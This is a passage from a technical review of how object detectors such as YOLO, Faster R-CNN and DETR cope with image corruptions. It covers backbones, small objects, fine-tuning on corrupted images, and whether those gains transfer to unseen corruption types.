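Some of Faster R-CNN's scores also look odd. Its answer stayed the same on all 100 images up to full-strength brightening, while YOLOv11s changed its answer at 25% strength on average. A lower confidence cutoff for Faster R-CNN could explain this, because the detector would keep reporting an object even as its confidence fell.

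The last entry in their ranking, with 39.6%, is listed as Detectron2, which is a software library rather than an architecture. Its best-known models belong to the R-CNN family. If the tested model was one of them, closely related models came first and last, and the ranking is weak evidence about architecture.

Finally, the two studies used YOLO models of different sizes. Pettersen and Zhu downloaded small versions (the "s" in the names stands for "small"), whereas Arsenos and colleagues trained large ones. *OD-VIRAT* shows that size alone can reverse a comparison. RetinaNet keeps 63% of its AP, which is more than YOLOX-Small keeps (55%) but less than YOLOX-Large does (78%).

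Training recipes are another likely cause. YOLO recipes usually make large random changes to colour and brightness and combine several photos into one, while the classic Faster R-CNN recipe does little more than flip images horizontally. Arsenos and colleagues followed each detector's own recipe, so their YOLO models may have benefited from the recipe rather than the architecture. Training Faster R-CNN with a YOLO recipe would test this, but neither study did so.

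Input size also differs. Michaelis and colleagues enlarged a typical COCO photo from 640 by 480 pixels to 1,067 by 800 for Faster R-CNN, which also enlarges the grains of noise. The YOLO models that Becker and colleagues tested receive a photo of that size at 640 pixels wide.

The aerial results are the better evidence for choosing a detector, because they measure correct detections and all eight detectors trained on the same photographs. They support choosing a large YOLO model over the tested Faster R-CNN for small, distant aircraft, but they don't show that YOLO architectures are more robust in general.

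### Backbones and detection heads

A detector has two main parts. The backbone converts the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that describe what is at each location. The head uses these maps to predict boxes and classes. Michaelis and colleagues found that a better backbone helps far more under corruption than a better head does. Three of their upgrades to the basic Faster R-CNN raise clean AP on COCO by almost the same amount, which makes the comparison easy:

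| Detector | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Clean gain | Corrupted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | 36.3 | 18.2 | – | – |
| Better head (Cascade R-CNN) | 40.4 | 20.1 | +4.1 | +1.9 |
| Larger backbone (ResNeXt-101) | 40.1 | 22.3 | +3.8 | +4.1 |
| Deformable filters in the backbone | 40.0 | 22.4 | +3.7 | +4.2 |

(Deformable filters can shift the points at which they sample the image, so that they fit an object's shape.)

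The gains from both backbone upgrades carry over fully to corrupted images, but less than half of the head's gain does. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a more sophisticated head can't extract information that the backbone has already lost. Faster R-CNN loses about 18 points on corrupted images with any of the four ordinary backbones they tried. They found a fixed loss across backbones for every type of corruption except blur.

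*Robust Onion* supports the same view with newer networks. Its most useful comparison involves GLEE, an open-vocabulary detector that comes with three different backbones in an otherwise shared framework. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image, and the other two are large transformers:

| GLEE backbone | Clean AP | Pixelation | Turbulence | Motion blur |
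|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.0 | 28.4 | 14.7 | 32.5 |
| Swin-L | 60.4 | 41.9 | 32.9 | 44.1 |
| EVA-02-L | 62.0 | 52.8 | 32.5 | 46.3 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with Swin-L adds 5 points on clean images and between 12 and 18 on corrupted ones. This makes the accuracy lost to corruption much smaller, whereas in 2019 a better backbone only kept that loss from growing. Swin-L is also much larger than ResNet-50, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its transformer design from the effect of its size.

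Different detectors with the same Swin-L backbone also keep similar shares of their AP. The largest difference between GLIP, MM-Grounding-DINO and GLEE on COCO is 15 percentage points, which isn't negligible but is small compared with the range across all the detectors, from 14% to 88% under pixelation. The study reports the same grouping by backbone for fog and salt-and-pepper noise. The amount of pre-training data was only weakly related to robustness.

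In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that DETR and Deformable DETR are about equally robust despite differing in accuracy, although more accurate detectors are usually more robust. *Robust Onion* also explains this result by the backbone, which the two detectors share. Liu's scores come from the separate version of COCO-C that simulates camera faults.

However, *OD-VIRAT* tests two versions of Deformable DETR that have the same ResNet-50 backbone but differ greatly in corrupted AP. The second version also proposes regions first and refines the boxes repeatedly, which raises clean AP by 3.4 points and corrupted AP by 10.4. The backbone is still the first thing to improve, but the rest of the detector can also matter a great deal.

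### Why pixel error is a poor guide

On PASCAL-C, the size of a corruption's pixel error doesn't predict how much accuracy a detector loses. Larger pixel errors were associated with slightly smaller losses, but with only 15 corruptions, that weak correlation could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that larger errors are harmless. Michaelis and colleagues explain the mismatch between pixel error and accuracy loss by local structure, which fog preserves and impulse noise destroys.

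The first layer of a network shows why local structure matters. In YOLOv10 this layer consists of filters that each look at a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. Consider a simple filter of that size that detects vertical edges by subtracting the average of the left column from the average of the right column. (A trained network learns its own filters, but edge detectors of this kind are common among them.) Suppose that it passes over an edge where the brightness rises by 0.2, and then over a flat grey wall with a value of 0.4. At severity 3, the results are roughly as follows:

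| Corruption | RMS pixel error on COCO | Average response to the edge | Typical false response on the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fog | 0.24 | 0.06 | close to 0 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The pixel errors follow from the image-quality measurements for COCO-Degradation, with impulse noise used in place of salt-and-pepper noise. The responses follow from the formulas for each corruption. For example, with Gaussian noise, each column averages three independent errors of 0.18, so the difference between the two columns has an error of 0.18 × √(2/3) = 0.15.

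Fog has the largest pixel error in the table but produces almost no false edges. It makes the real edge fainter, though the edge still stands out from the wall. Gaussian noise leaves the average response to the edge unchanged but fills the wall with false edges nearly as strong as the real one.

Salt-and-pepper noise is more erratic. If one of the three values in a column turns white, the column's average rises by 0.6/3 = 0.2, as much as at a real edge. Severity 3 leaves 91% of the values untouched, but at 43% of positions it replaces at least one of the six values that the filter uses, which can disturb the first layer's response there.

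Snow adds false edges and erases real ones in bright areas. A network could in principle amplify the faint edges in fog, but amplification can't restore an edge between two pixels that are both at maximum brightness.

Fog still lowers accuracy, by 17.7 points on Foggy Cityscapes. A detector trained on clear photographs has learned from edges of normal strength and may give little weight to the much weaker ones in fog.

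### Coarse and fine detail

We can also describe this in terms of spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky that fades gradually towards the horizon is a low-frequency pattern, and the spokes of a bicycle wheel are a high-frequency one. Most of the variation in ordinary photographs is at low frequencies, so fine detail, which is high-frequency, is comparatively weak. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it overwhelms fine detail first.

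Noise destroys fine texture but leaves coarse shapes visible, because averaging over many pixels reduces the noise. At severity 3, the difference between two neighbouring pixels has a noise error of 0.18 × √2 = 0.25, which hides a real difference of 0.2. If the two areas are instead blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, averaging reduces the error to 0.03, and the same difference is easy to see. Fog, in contrast, weakens coarse and fine detail by the same factor and adds a mostly smooth pattern on top.

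Yin and colleagues developed this account for image classifiers in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). They added wave patterns of a single frequency to images and found that a normally trained classifier was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. This is consistent with the harm done by noise and with YOLO-World's drop from 45.4 to 10.1 AP under pixelation, which removes fine detail without adding noise. The classifier and YOLO-World results both suggest that the networks depend heavily on fine detail, even where a person could recognise the object from its outline.

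Frequency doesn't explain every result. Brightening a photo is about the lowest-frequency change possible, yet brightening at only a quarter of full strength changed the output of Pettersen and Zhu's YOLO models. Clipping may be the cause, since strong brightening turns light areas pure white.

### Early layers

If corruption mainly disturbs fine detail, its effects should appear early in the network, where the filters respond to small patches. *Robust Onion* examines this by comparing the internal features of clean and heavily pixelated images at different depths in three detectors. It plots these features with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map. The clean and pixelated images form separate clusters in the shallow layers and overlap much more in the deeper layers.

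A map of this kind can exaggerate the separation between groups, but measurements by Becker and colleagues also support a separation. They averaged YOLOv10's features over clean images and measured how far each test image was from that average. With only the last backbone layer, a mildly corrupted image was farther away than a clean one in 54% of comparisons, barely better than chance. With six layers from different depths, this rose to 64%. At severity 5, the figures were 65% with the last layer and 80% with six layers. Much of the trace of corruption is therefore missing from the last layer.

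Early layers ought to respond when an image's texture changes, so a trace there doesn't necessarily mean damage, but there is evidence that the two are related. Becker and colleagues trained their monitor to sort images by their degradation, using features from all these layers. Across 24 distortions at five severities, they compared how easily the monitor recognised each distortion with how much AP YOLOv10 lost. The rank correlation was 0.85, so the distortions that were easiest to recognise from the detector's features also tended to be the most harmful. The linear correlation was only 0.41, partly because recognition reaches nearly 100% for many distortions while the losses keep growing.

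This looks much better than the 2019 result for pixel error, but the two tests differ because the newer one includes every severity as a separate data point. Raising the severity usually increases both the trace and the loss, which alone would produce a positive correlation.

### Small objects

Small objects depend on fine detail more than large ones do. Suppose a car is 100 pixels wide and its wheel is 20. The wheel covers about 400 pixels, and averaging over them reduces noise of 0.18 to 0.009. If the car is only 20 pixels wide, the wheel covers about 16 pixels, and averaging reduces the noise only to 0.045, which is five times as large. Pixelation affects small objects even more drastically. In *Robust Onion*, severity 3 shrinks the image to an eighth of its width and height before enlarging it again, so an object 32 pixels wide is first reduced to 4 pixels.

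Detectors also tend to find small objects using the finer feature maps from earlier layers, where corruption has the strongest effect. This may add to the accuracy lost on small objects.

*OD-VIRAT* reports separate scores by object size. These are the shares of AP that four detectors keep under its four corruptions:

| Detector | Small objects | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, two-stage, ResNet-50 | 47% | 70% | 89% |
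| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 59% | 64% | 74% |
| RTMDet-Large | 77% | 80% | 86% |
| YOLOX-Large | 80% | 66% | 72% |

Under corruption, three of the four detectors keep a smaller share of their clean AP on small objects than on larger ones. YOLOX-Large is the exception, perhaps because its clean AP on small objects is only 36, compared with 60 for RetinaNet. If it misses the hardest small objects even in clear images, the ones it does find are probably easier to detect and so more likely to be found in corrupted images too.

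The number of objects in the photo also affects how much accuracy a detector loses. *Robust Onion* finds that detectors perform very well on pixelated photos that contain only one object. Performance starts to drop with more than three objects, and the decline levels off at about ten. How much the objects overlap and how common their class is make hardly any difference.

The choice of test photographs can make a detector look robust. About 42% of the objects in COCO are at most 32 by 32 pixels, compared with about 10% in ODinW-13, a collection of 13 smaller datasets. Half of the photos in ODinW-13 show a single object. Under strong pixelation, detectors keep around 60% of their AP on ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they keep on COCO.

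## Does fine-tuning on corrupted images help with those same corruptions?

Fine-tuning on corrupted images usually helps with those same corruptions, but only partly. In the experiments below that report both clean and corrupted AP, training with corrupted images usually closes between a quarter and half of the gap between them. AP on clean images often drops by less than 2 points, but it can drop by 9 or more.

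### The procedure

Fine-tuning repeats the detector's original training on a smaller scale, with an extra step that corrupts some of the images:

1. Load the weights of a standard detector.
2. Take a batch of labelled training images and pick some of them at random, for example half. The others stay clean.
3. For each picked image, draw a corruption type and a severity, and apply them with new random numbers.
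4. Keep the original boxes and class names.
5. Run the detector on the batch, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly.
6. Repeat this for several passes through the training images (epochs), saving a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) after each.
7. Keep the checkpoint that scores best on separate validation images.

Because of the fresh draw in step 3, the same photo can be clean in one epoch and noisy in the next, so the detector can't memorise a particular noise pattern. At high severities, step 4 may teach the detector to guess. If fog has hidden a distant car completely, training still pushes the detector to report a car where the image shows only grey.

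The learning rate sets the size of the adjustments in step 5. If it is too high, fine-tuning quickly overwrites what the detector learned from clean images. In *An Empirical Study to Repair Deep Object Detectors*, a University of Alberta thesis, Yue (2023) kept the learning rate constant at its final value from the original training.

Some parts of the network can stay frozen, meaning that fine-tuning doesn't change them. Many detectors contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using a stored mean and variance. Corruption shifts these statistics, so it seems sensible to update them during fine-tuning. Yue tested this in a pilot experiment:

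| Statistics in original training | Statistics in fine-tuning | Clean AP | Corrupted AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | (no fine-tuning) | 36.5 | 26.0 |
| Frozen | Frozen | 35.2 | 31.0 |
| Frozen | Updated | 30.0 | 26.2 |
| Updated | (no fine-tuning) | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| Updated | Updated | 35.2 | 30.8 |

Updating the statistics during fine-tuning works well if the original training also updated them. If the original training froze them, updating them eliminates the gain on corrupted images and lowers performance on clean images by 6.5 points.

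Other changes to the training recipe can cause similar problems. In another of Yue's pilots, mosaic augmentation, which combines four photos into one, reduced the fine-tuned AP on corrupted images from 21.4 to 18.4. With MixUp, which blends two photos, about 60% of the tested combinations of detector and corruption did worse than before any fine-tuning. The thesis suggests that MixUp failed because the original training hadn't used it.

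Freezing the early layers is a common way to save time, but I would avoid it here. The effects of corruption show up clearly in those layers, so they are probably among the layers that need to change.

The validation images in step 7 must not contain any corruption that will later count as unseen. If a developer keeps the checkpoint that does best on snow, snow has influenced the choice of detector even if the detector never trained on snowy images. Validation can use clean photos and photos with the training corruptions, as long as they are not the test photos. Yue reports results from the epoch with the best average of clean and corrupted AP, apparently measured on the test images, which makes the results look slightly too good.

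A careful experiment also needs a control, a second copy of the detector that gets the same amount of extra training but only on clean images. Without it, part of an apparent gain in robustness may come from the longer training.

### Gains on seen corruptions

Yue fine-tuned seven detectors on COCO images, separately for each of the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3. For each of the 105 pairs of detector and corruption, Yue collected the images on which the corruption lowered the detector's AP. Yue then fine-tuned the detector for eight epochs on a random 1,000 of these images, together with their clean versions, and used the rest as the corrupted test set. Every experiment was repeated five times with different random splits.

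Fine-tuning on the mixture raised the average of clean and corrupted AP by about 10% of its starting value. It helped with all 15 corruptions, most of all with pixelation. The improvement was statistically significant in all but two of the 105 pairs, both involving brightening, which does little harm even without fine-tuning.

In one example, apparently with Gaussian noise, AP on corrupted images rose from 16.3 to 21.4 after fine-tuning, while AP on clean images fell from 36.6 to 35.8. AP rose by 7.9 points for large objects and 2.2 points for small ones, about a third of the starting score in each case.

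More images helped further. One pass over 8,000 different corrupted images gave almost the same result as eight passes over 1,000 images. With the whole COCO training set of 118,287 images, corrupted AP reached 24.6, and clean AP was 36.3, only 0.3 points below the original.

Yue's test probably exaggerates the gain somewhat, because it includes only images on which the original detector got worse. A different detector that was equally robust overall would tend to score higher than the original on these images, since some of its failures would be on other images.

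Two other studies trained detectors on mixtures of clean and corrupted images without clearly fine-tuning a finished detector. Ofori-Oduro and Amer, in *Defending Object Detection Models against Image Distortions*, trained YOLOv4 on all the clean PASCAL images plus half as many corrupted ones. They divided the corrupted images equally among the 15 standard types, so each type had only one image for every 30 clean ones. Average AP50 on the 15 corruptions rose by 10.11 points, and clean AP50 fell by 1.32. When they trained the standard detector five times, its clean score varied with a standard deviation of only 0.16, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. (They use this result to argue for their own augmentation method, which a later section covers.)

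In *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models*, Nabahirwa, Song and colleagues (2025) trained YOLOv12 from scratch to find four kinds of sea animals in underwater photos. They compared training sets in which 0%, 10% and 66% of the images were noisy.

| Training | Clean score | Corrupted score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue, 1,000 corrupted images | 36.6 → 35.8 | 16.3 → 21.4 | 25% |
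| Yue, 118,287 corrupted images | 36.6 → 36.3 | 16.3 → 24.6 | 41% |
| Ofori-Oduro and Amer, 15 types | 83.3 → 82.0 | 52.5 → 62.6 | 33% |
| Nabahirwa and colleagues, 10% noisy | 50.4 → 50.5 | 15.1 → 29.8 | 42% |
| Nabahirwa and colleagues, 66% noisy | 50.4 → 41.5 | 15.1 → 25.9 | 31% |

The shares are calculated from the published scores and can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies differ in photographs, corruptions and type of AP. Yue's shares are also approximate, because the clean and corrupted scores come from different sets of images. Even a detector trained on exactly the corruption in the test remains far below its clean score. Training may be unable to recover some of the lost accuracy, because strong noise destroys information in the image.

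### Why 66% noise did worse than 10%

The two underwater mixtures used the same noise. Half of the noisy images received three rounds of Gaussian noise, each with a σ of 0.05. Because the rounds are independent, their combined σ is 0.05 × √3 ≈ 0.087, about the same as severity 1. In the other half, salt-and-pepper noise replaced 2% of the pixels, which is milder than severity 1.

Training lasted up to 60 epochs, and the program chose the noisy images anew for each batch. Over 60 epochs with 10% noise, each photo appeared about 6 times with noise and 54 without. With 66%, it appeared about 40 times with noise and 20 without. Six noisy views may be enough to learn to ignore the grain. After that, each additional noisy view replaces a clean one, which shows the sea urchin much more clearly.

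The scores fit this explanation. Under noise, the detector fine-tuned on the 66% mixture kept 62% of its clean AP, compared with 59% for the 10% mixture, so the extra noise made it slightly less sensitive to noise. But its clean AP was only 41.5, compared with 50.5 for the 10% mixture, and this outweighed the small advantage.

Nabahirwa and colleagues suggest that the detector may have overfitted to the distortion patterns in its training images. That could explain why it performed worse on clean images, but such a detector should do especially well on noisy test images unless their noise differed from the training noise.

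The noise in the training images may have differed from the noise in the test images. Elsewhere in the study, each noisy test image combines Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, whereas each noisy training image has only one of the two. The noisy test set also seems to have changed between experiments. The detector trained on clean images has an AP50 of 19.2 under noise in the main comparison but 29.2 in the experiment with mixtures, although its clean AP50 is 77.0 in both.

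A 10% share of noisy images isn't a general optimum. The study compares only two noisy mixtures, and a 30% share might have beaten both. Training from scratch also makes clean images more valuable, because the detector has to learn the animals and the noise at the same time. A detector already trained on the animals can probably take a larger share of noisy images without losing much accuracy on clean ones. Yue's fine-tuning used equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, and clean AP fell by less than a point.

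### Fog in every training image

Pouladi and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of pre-trained YOLO11 for 100 epochs to detect small drones against the sky. In different versions of the training set, they replaced 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100% of the photos with foggy copies, each at one of five fog strengths chosen at random.

Every training mixture with foggy images raised the mean AP over the five fog strengths. It also reduced the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of AP across the strengths divided by the mean, so the detectors' performance depended less on how thick the fog was. Most of the improvement came from including any fog at all, and the differences between the foggy mixtures were smaller. The detectors trained only on clear photos mostly failed by missing drones rather than reporting false ones, and training with fog greatly reduced these misses.

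The study shows its AP results only in charts, but it gives exact scores for following drones through four videos from another dataset. The measure is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which is 1 minus the number of misses, false alarms and identity mix-ups divided by the number of true objects. These are averages over the four videos with the tracking program ByteTrack, in per cent:

| Detector | Video | No fog in training | 50% foggy | 100% foggy |
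|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n (smallest) | clear | 69 | 80 | 70 |
| YOLO11s | clear | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| YOLO11m (largest) | clear | 64 | 82 | 78 |
| YOLO11n | thickest fog | 10 | 40 | 43 |
| YOLO11s | thickest fog | 10 | 53 | 71 |
| YOLO11m | thickest fog | 11 | 54 | 38 |

In the thickest fog, both foggy mixtures beat clean training in all 12 combinations of detector and video. The largest detector does better there with the 50% mixture, and the other two do better with 100%. On clear videos, 50% is best for all three sizes. Four videos are too few to determine the exact ratio to use, but these results show no sign of the damage that the 66% mixture did underwater.

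Several things may explain this. The drone detectors started from pre-trained weights. Fog also leaves edges in place, so a foggy photo still shows the shape of a drone. And a fifth of the "100% foggy" photos have only the weakest fog, which is fairly thin, so the detector still trains on many nearly clean images.

### Stronger than anything in training

The drone study used the same five fog strengths for training and testing, so it doesn't show how well the detectors work in thicker fog. A new severity of a familiar corruption is a harder test than the training conditions, but an easier one than a new type of corruption, because the kind of damage stays the same.

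Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, tested this with simulated rain on KITTI street scenes. Their program draws nearby drops as individual streaks and distant ones as a thin fog. Training from scratch on rainy images failed to converge, so they fine-tuned existing detectors. They used curriculum learning, which starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. They trained Faster R-CNN for ten epochs on 1,000 images with 25 mm of rain per hour, then did the same at 50, 75 and 100 mm, keeping the learning rate at 0.0004.

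They then tested the detector on 1,000 other images:

| Rainfall | In fine-tuning? | Standard detector, mAP | Fine-tuned, mAP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm per hour | yes | 60.9 | 64.5 | 3.6 |
| 200 mm per hour | no | 55.4 | 62.4 | 7.0 |

Doubling the rainfall lowered the standard detector's score by another 5.5 points, but the fine-tuned detector's by only 2.1. The gain from fine-tuning was therefore 3.4 points larger at the new severity than at the strongest one used in training.

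Raising the rainfall from 100 to 200 mm per hour adds streaks and lowers contrast, but the scene is still far from hidden. For the foggy part of the rain, the transmission is exp(−0.312 R^0.67 d), where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d is the distance, presumably in kilometres. A car 50 m away therefore keeps 71% of its contrast at 100 mm per hour and 58% at 200 mm per hour. Going from severity 3 to severity 5 of Gaussian noise, which more than doubles σ, could be a much bigger change for a detector.

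Accuracy in clear weather also rose slightly, even though the fine-tuning used only rainy images. This suggests that some of the gain may come from the extra training on street scenes. Halder and colleagues compare the fine-tuned detector with the untouched original, not with one that got the same extra training on clear images. But extra training alone doesn't easily explain why the gain nearly doubled between 100 and 200 mm, so the rain in the images probably accounts for a good part of it.

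Some corruptions change in more complex ways than rain does here as they get stronger. In ImageNet-C, a detector fine-tuned on snow at severities 1 to 3 would face snow at severity 5 that is both heavier and partly different in kind.

### Overtraining and forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Yue tracked this while fine-tuning RetinaNet on Gaussian noise for 100 epochs. After some epochs, corrupted AP stopped rising but clean AP kept falling, so further training only did harm.

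Clean images in the mixture slowed the forgetting but didn't stop it. Without them, the detector gained more on corrupted images but lost too much on clean ones. In the worst case the thesis mentions, fine-tuning DETR only on images with zoom blur reduced its clean AP by 41%. The rain experiment shows that leaving out clean images doesn't always have this effect, perhaps because light rain leaves most of a picture unchanged.

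Whether a given loss on clean images is worth accepting depends on how often the detector will meet corrupted ones. Suppose a fraction w of its images are corrupted. Fine-tuning pays off on average if

w × (gain on corrupted images) > (1 − w) × (loss on clean images).

In Yue's example with 1,000 images, the gain is 5.1 points and the loss is 0.8, so w has to be more than 0.8/5.9, or 14%. With the full COCO training set, the threshold drops to 3%. For the underwater detector with 66% noise it is 45%, and the 10% mixture is better at any value of w. (AP doesn't average exactly like this over a mixed set of images, so these are rough figures. They also assume that the corruption in use resembles the one in the test.)

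Pettersen and Zhu report signs of overtraining in YOLOv5s detectors that find traffic cones for an autonomous racing car. The original detector first failed at 83.9% of full effect strength, averaged over seven weather and lighting effects. The next version, trained further on synthetic versions of all seven effects, first failed at 89.6%. Two later versions, the first trained on more synthetic images and the second also on natural bad-weather images, scored slightly below 89.6% but above the original.

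Results for individual corruptions varied widely around the average. The threshold rose from 65% to 92.5% for sun flare and from 86.7% to 100% for brightening, but by only 2 to 5 points for rain and darkness. Fog showed no clear pattern. For snow, the threshold fell from 72.4% with the original detector to 69.7% with the best retrained version, even though the training images included snow.

Pettersen and Zhu interpret the declines as diminishing returns and possibly forgetting, but their evidence is weak. The test had only 100 images, so small differences between versions could be due to chance. The first retrained version also received extra pictures of orange cones, which were rare in the original training set, so the weather images weren't the only change. The measure doesn't use the ground truth, so it can't show whether accuracy on clean images rose or fell.

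The snow result may also be due less to forgetting than to the snow program. The program's first step sharply lowered the confidence of the four detectors in the other test. If the same happens with the cone detectors, a small change in confidence could make a detector "fail" at that first step, even if it copes better with heavier snow.

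## Does the gain carry over to corruption types left out of training?

Fine-tuning on noise helps image classifiers with other kinds of noise, but barely helps with snow or fog. There is much less evidence on how detectors handle unseen corruptions. It suggests the same pattern, but doesn't include the obvious experiment of fine-tuning a detector on Gaussian noise alone and scoring it separately on the other five corruptions.

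### A test with held-out types

A fair test leaves some corruption types out of fine-tuning and then scores the detector on each omitted type separately. Six types allow 2⁶ = 64 training sets. The set with no corruptions is the clean-only control, and the set with all six shows how much fine-tuning can recover when every type is seen in training. Each of the other 62 sets leaves out between one and five types.

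Running all 64 is feasible because, with Yue's smaller recipe, they would process about a million images in total, fewer than nine passes through the COCO training set. Even 13 runs would be enough to answer most of the question: six that each use one type, six that each leave one out, and the control.

For a training set A and an unseen type b, the gain is

gain(A → b) = AP under b after fine-tuning on A − AP under b for the control.

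The gain on b is easier to interpret alongside the gain from fine-tuning on b itself. Suppose that AP under snow is 14 for the control, 16 after fine-tuning on noise and 22 after fine-tuning on snow. Fine-tuning on noise then gives 2 points, or 25% of the 8-point gain from fine-tuning on snow. Without that comparison, a 2-point gain could mean that the training transferred poorly, or that heavy snow hides so much that no training helps much. A report should also give the AP on clean images with each result.

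The scoring needs extra code only for haze. The tool described in MMDetection's *robustness benchmarking* can score one group of corruptions, such as noise or weather, or a custom list such as Gaussian noise, zoom blur and snow.

Some corruption types left out of training are nearly the same as types included in it. If a study makes haze and fog with the same scattering formula, a detector fine-tuned on fog has in effect seen haze at another strength, so both should be in the training set or both out of it. Testing a familiar type made by an unfamiliar program is also useful. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a toolkit for testing detectors and segmentation networks, includes both the standard corruptions and the depth-aware versions by Kar and colleagues, so a detector fine-tuned on fog from one program can be tested on fog from the other.

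The held-out types also mustn't influence settings such as the noise strength, just as they mustn't influence the choice of checkpoint.

### Training on one distortion at a time

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues ran an early version of this test on classifiers in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They reduced ImageNet to 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on one distortion at a time. The distortions included blur, low contrast, salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to every pixel.

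Each network beat people on the distortion it was trained on, wherever human scores were available. On other distortions, the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt performance. The most striking failure was between salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which look much alike to a person. A network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other.

Training on more types of distortion didn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight distortions each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks did well on the eight distortions in their training. They scored only 11–14% on the noise that was left out, while a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

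Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on uniform noise plus one other distortion. These networks did better on a few distortions left out of their training, but they had trained for 200 epochs instead of 100, and the researchers suspect that the longer training explains much of the improvement.

Later detection papers cite this work as a warning. Michaelis and colleagues use it to argue that adding several distortions to the training images isn't enough for general robustness. Every network in the 2018 training experiments started from random weights, although both their paper and *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2023) describe the result as one about fine-tuning. Kotyan and Vargas also mention a study by Vasiljevic and colleagues that did use fine-tuning and found that training on one kind of blur wasn't enough to handle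 other kinds.

### Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise

Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues at the same university got a much better result. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch and leaving the other half clean. Of the strengths they tried, a σ of 0.5 worked best, which is stronger than severity 5.

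Accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. On the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions that aren't noise, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1% on average. The individual scores show where this gain came from:

| Unseen corruptions | Accuracy before (%) | After (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (shot and impulse) | 25.5 | 58.0 | +32.5 |
| Blur (four types) | 35.3 | 42.5 | +7.2 |
| Digital (four types) | 45.5 | 51.5 | +6.0 |
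| Weather (four types) | 46.3 | 47.8 | +1.5 |

Training only on Gaussian noise helped almost as much with other types of noise. The network scored 58% on Gaussian noise, 59% on shot noise and 57% on impulse noise. It improved very little on weather corruptions overall. Accuracy rose by 6 points under frost and 2 under snow, stayed the same under brightening, and fell by 2 under fog, so frost accounts for all of the net gain.

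### The transfer table

These results fill four of the 30 cells for unseen corruptions in a table of the six corruption types. The numbers are classification accuracy in per cent, not AP, before and after fine-tuning. Impulse noise stands in for salt-and-pepper noise. A dash means no study discussed here gives a usable figure.

| Fine-tuned on | Gaussian | Poisson | Salt-and-pepper | Snow | Haze | Fog |
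|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | seen | 27 → 59 | 24 → 57 | 33 → 35 | – | 46 → 44 |
| Poisson | – | seen | – | – | – | – |
| Salt-and-pepper | – | – | seen | – | – | – |
| Snow | – | – | – | seen | – | – |
| Haze | – | – | – | – | seen | – |
| Fog | – | – | – | – | – | seen |

Fine-tuning closed about 65% of the gap for Poisson noise, 63% for salt-and-pepper noise and 6% for snow, but widened it by 6% for fog. Averaged over the four unseen types, accuracy rises from 32.5% to 48.8%, which closes 37% of the gap. This average overstates general robustness, because average accuracy on snow and fog alone stays at 39.5%. Any average over unseen types therefore needs separate figures for noise and weather.

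Fine-tuning on speckle noise gave the same pattern as the Gaussian row. Speckle noise, like Poisson noise, is stronger in bright areas, and it isn't one of the 15 test types. After fine-tuning on it, the classifier of Rusak and colleagues scored 55% on Gaussian noise, 58% on shot noise and 49% on impulse noise, all at least 25 points higher than before. Its score on snow rose by 1 point, and its score on fog stayed the same.

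The closest evidence for the salt-and-pepper row is the 2018 network's failure on uniform noise. The row stays empty because uniform noise isn't one of the six corruption types, but the result is a reason not to assume that every type of noise transfers as well as Gaussian noise does.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies contradict each other most clearly on transfer between noises. Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise more than doubled accuracy under impulse noise in 2020, whereas training on uniform noise left a network close to guessing on salt-and-pepper noise in 2018. Their methods differed in several ways:

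| | Geirhos and colleagues, single-noise networks | Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | random | already trained on ImageNet |
| Clean images in training | one in eight at most | half |
| Noise | up to 95% of pixels replaced, or uniform noise on low-contrast grey images | Gaussian, σ = 0.5, full contrast |
| Images | about a fifth of ImageNet, 16 categories | ImageNet, 1,000 categories |

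Rusak and colleagues point to the much stronger noise in the earlier study, and the settings support this. Geirhos and colleagues drew the fraction of replaced pixels from eight values, five of which exceed the 27% used at severity 5. Before adding uniform noise, they converted each photo to grey and cut its contrast to 30%. This makes the noise 3.3 times as strong relative to the picture, so a standard deviation of 0.15 hides about as much as 0.5 would at full contrast. A network trained mainly on such images may learn little more than how to recognise what is left under one particular noise.

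The starting weights probably matter too. Rusak and colleagues trained a network on Gaussian noise from scratch, for 120 epochs, and got worse results than with fine-tuning. They mention an earlier study by Ford and colleagues that found only a small benefit from Gaussian noise. That study also trained from scratch, but it added noise to every image and used a different network, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much each difference contributed.

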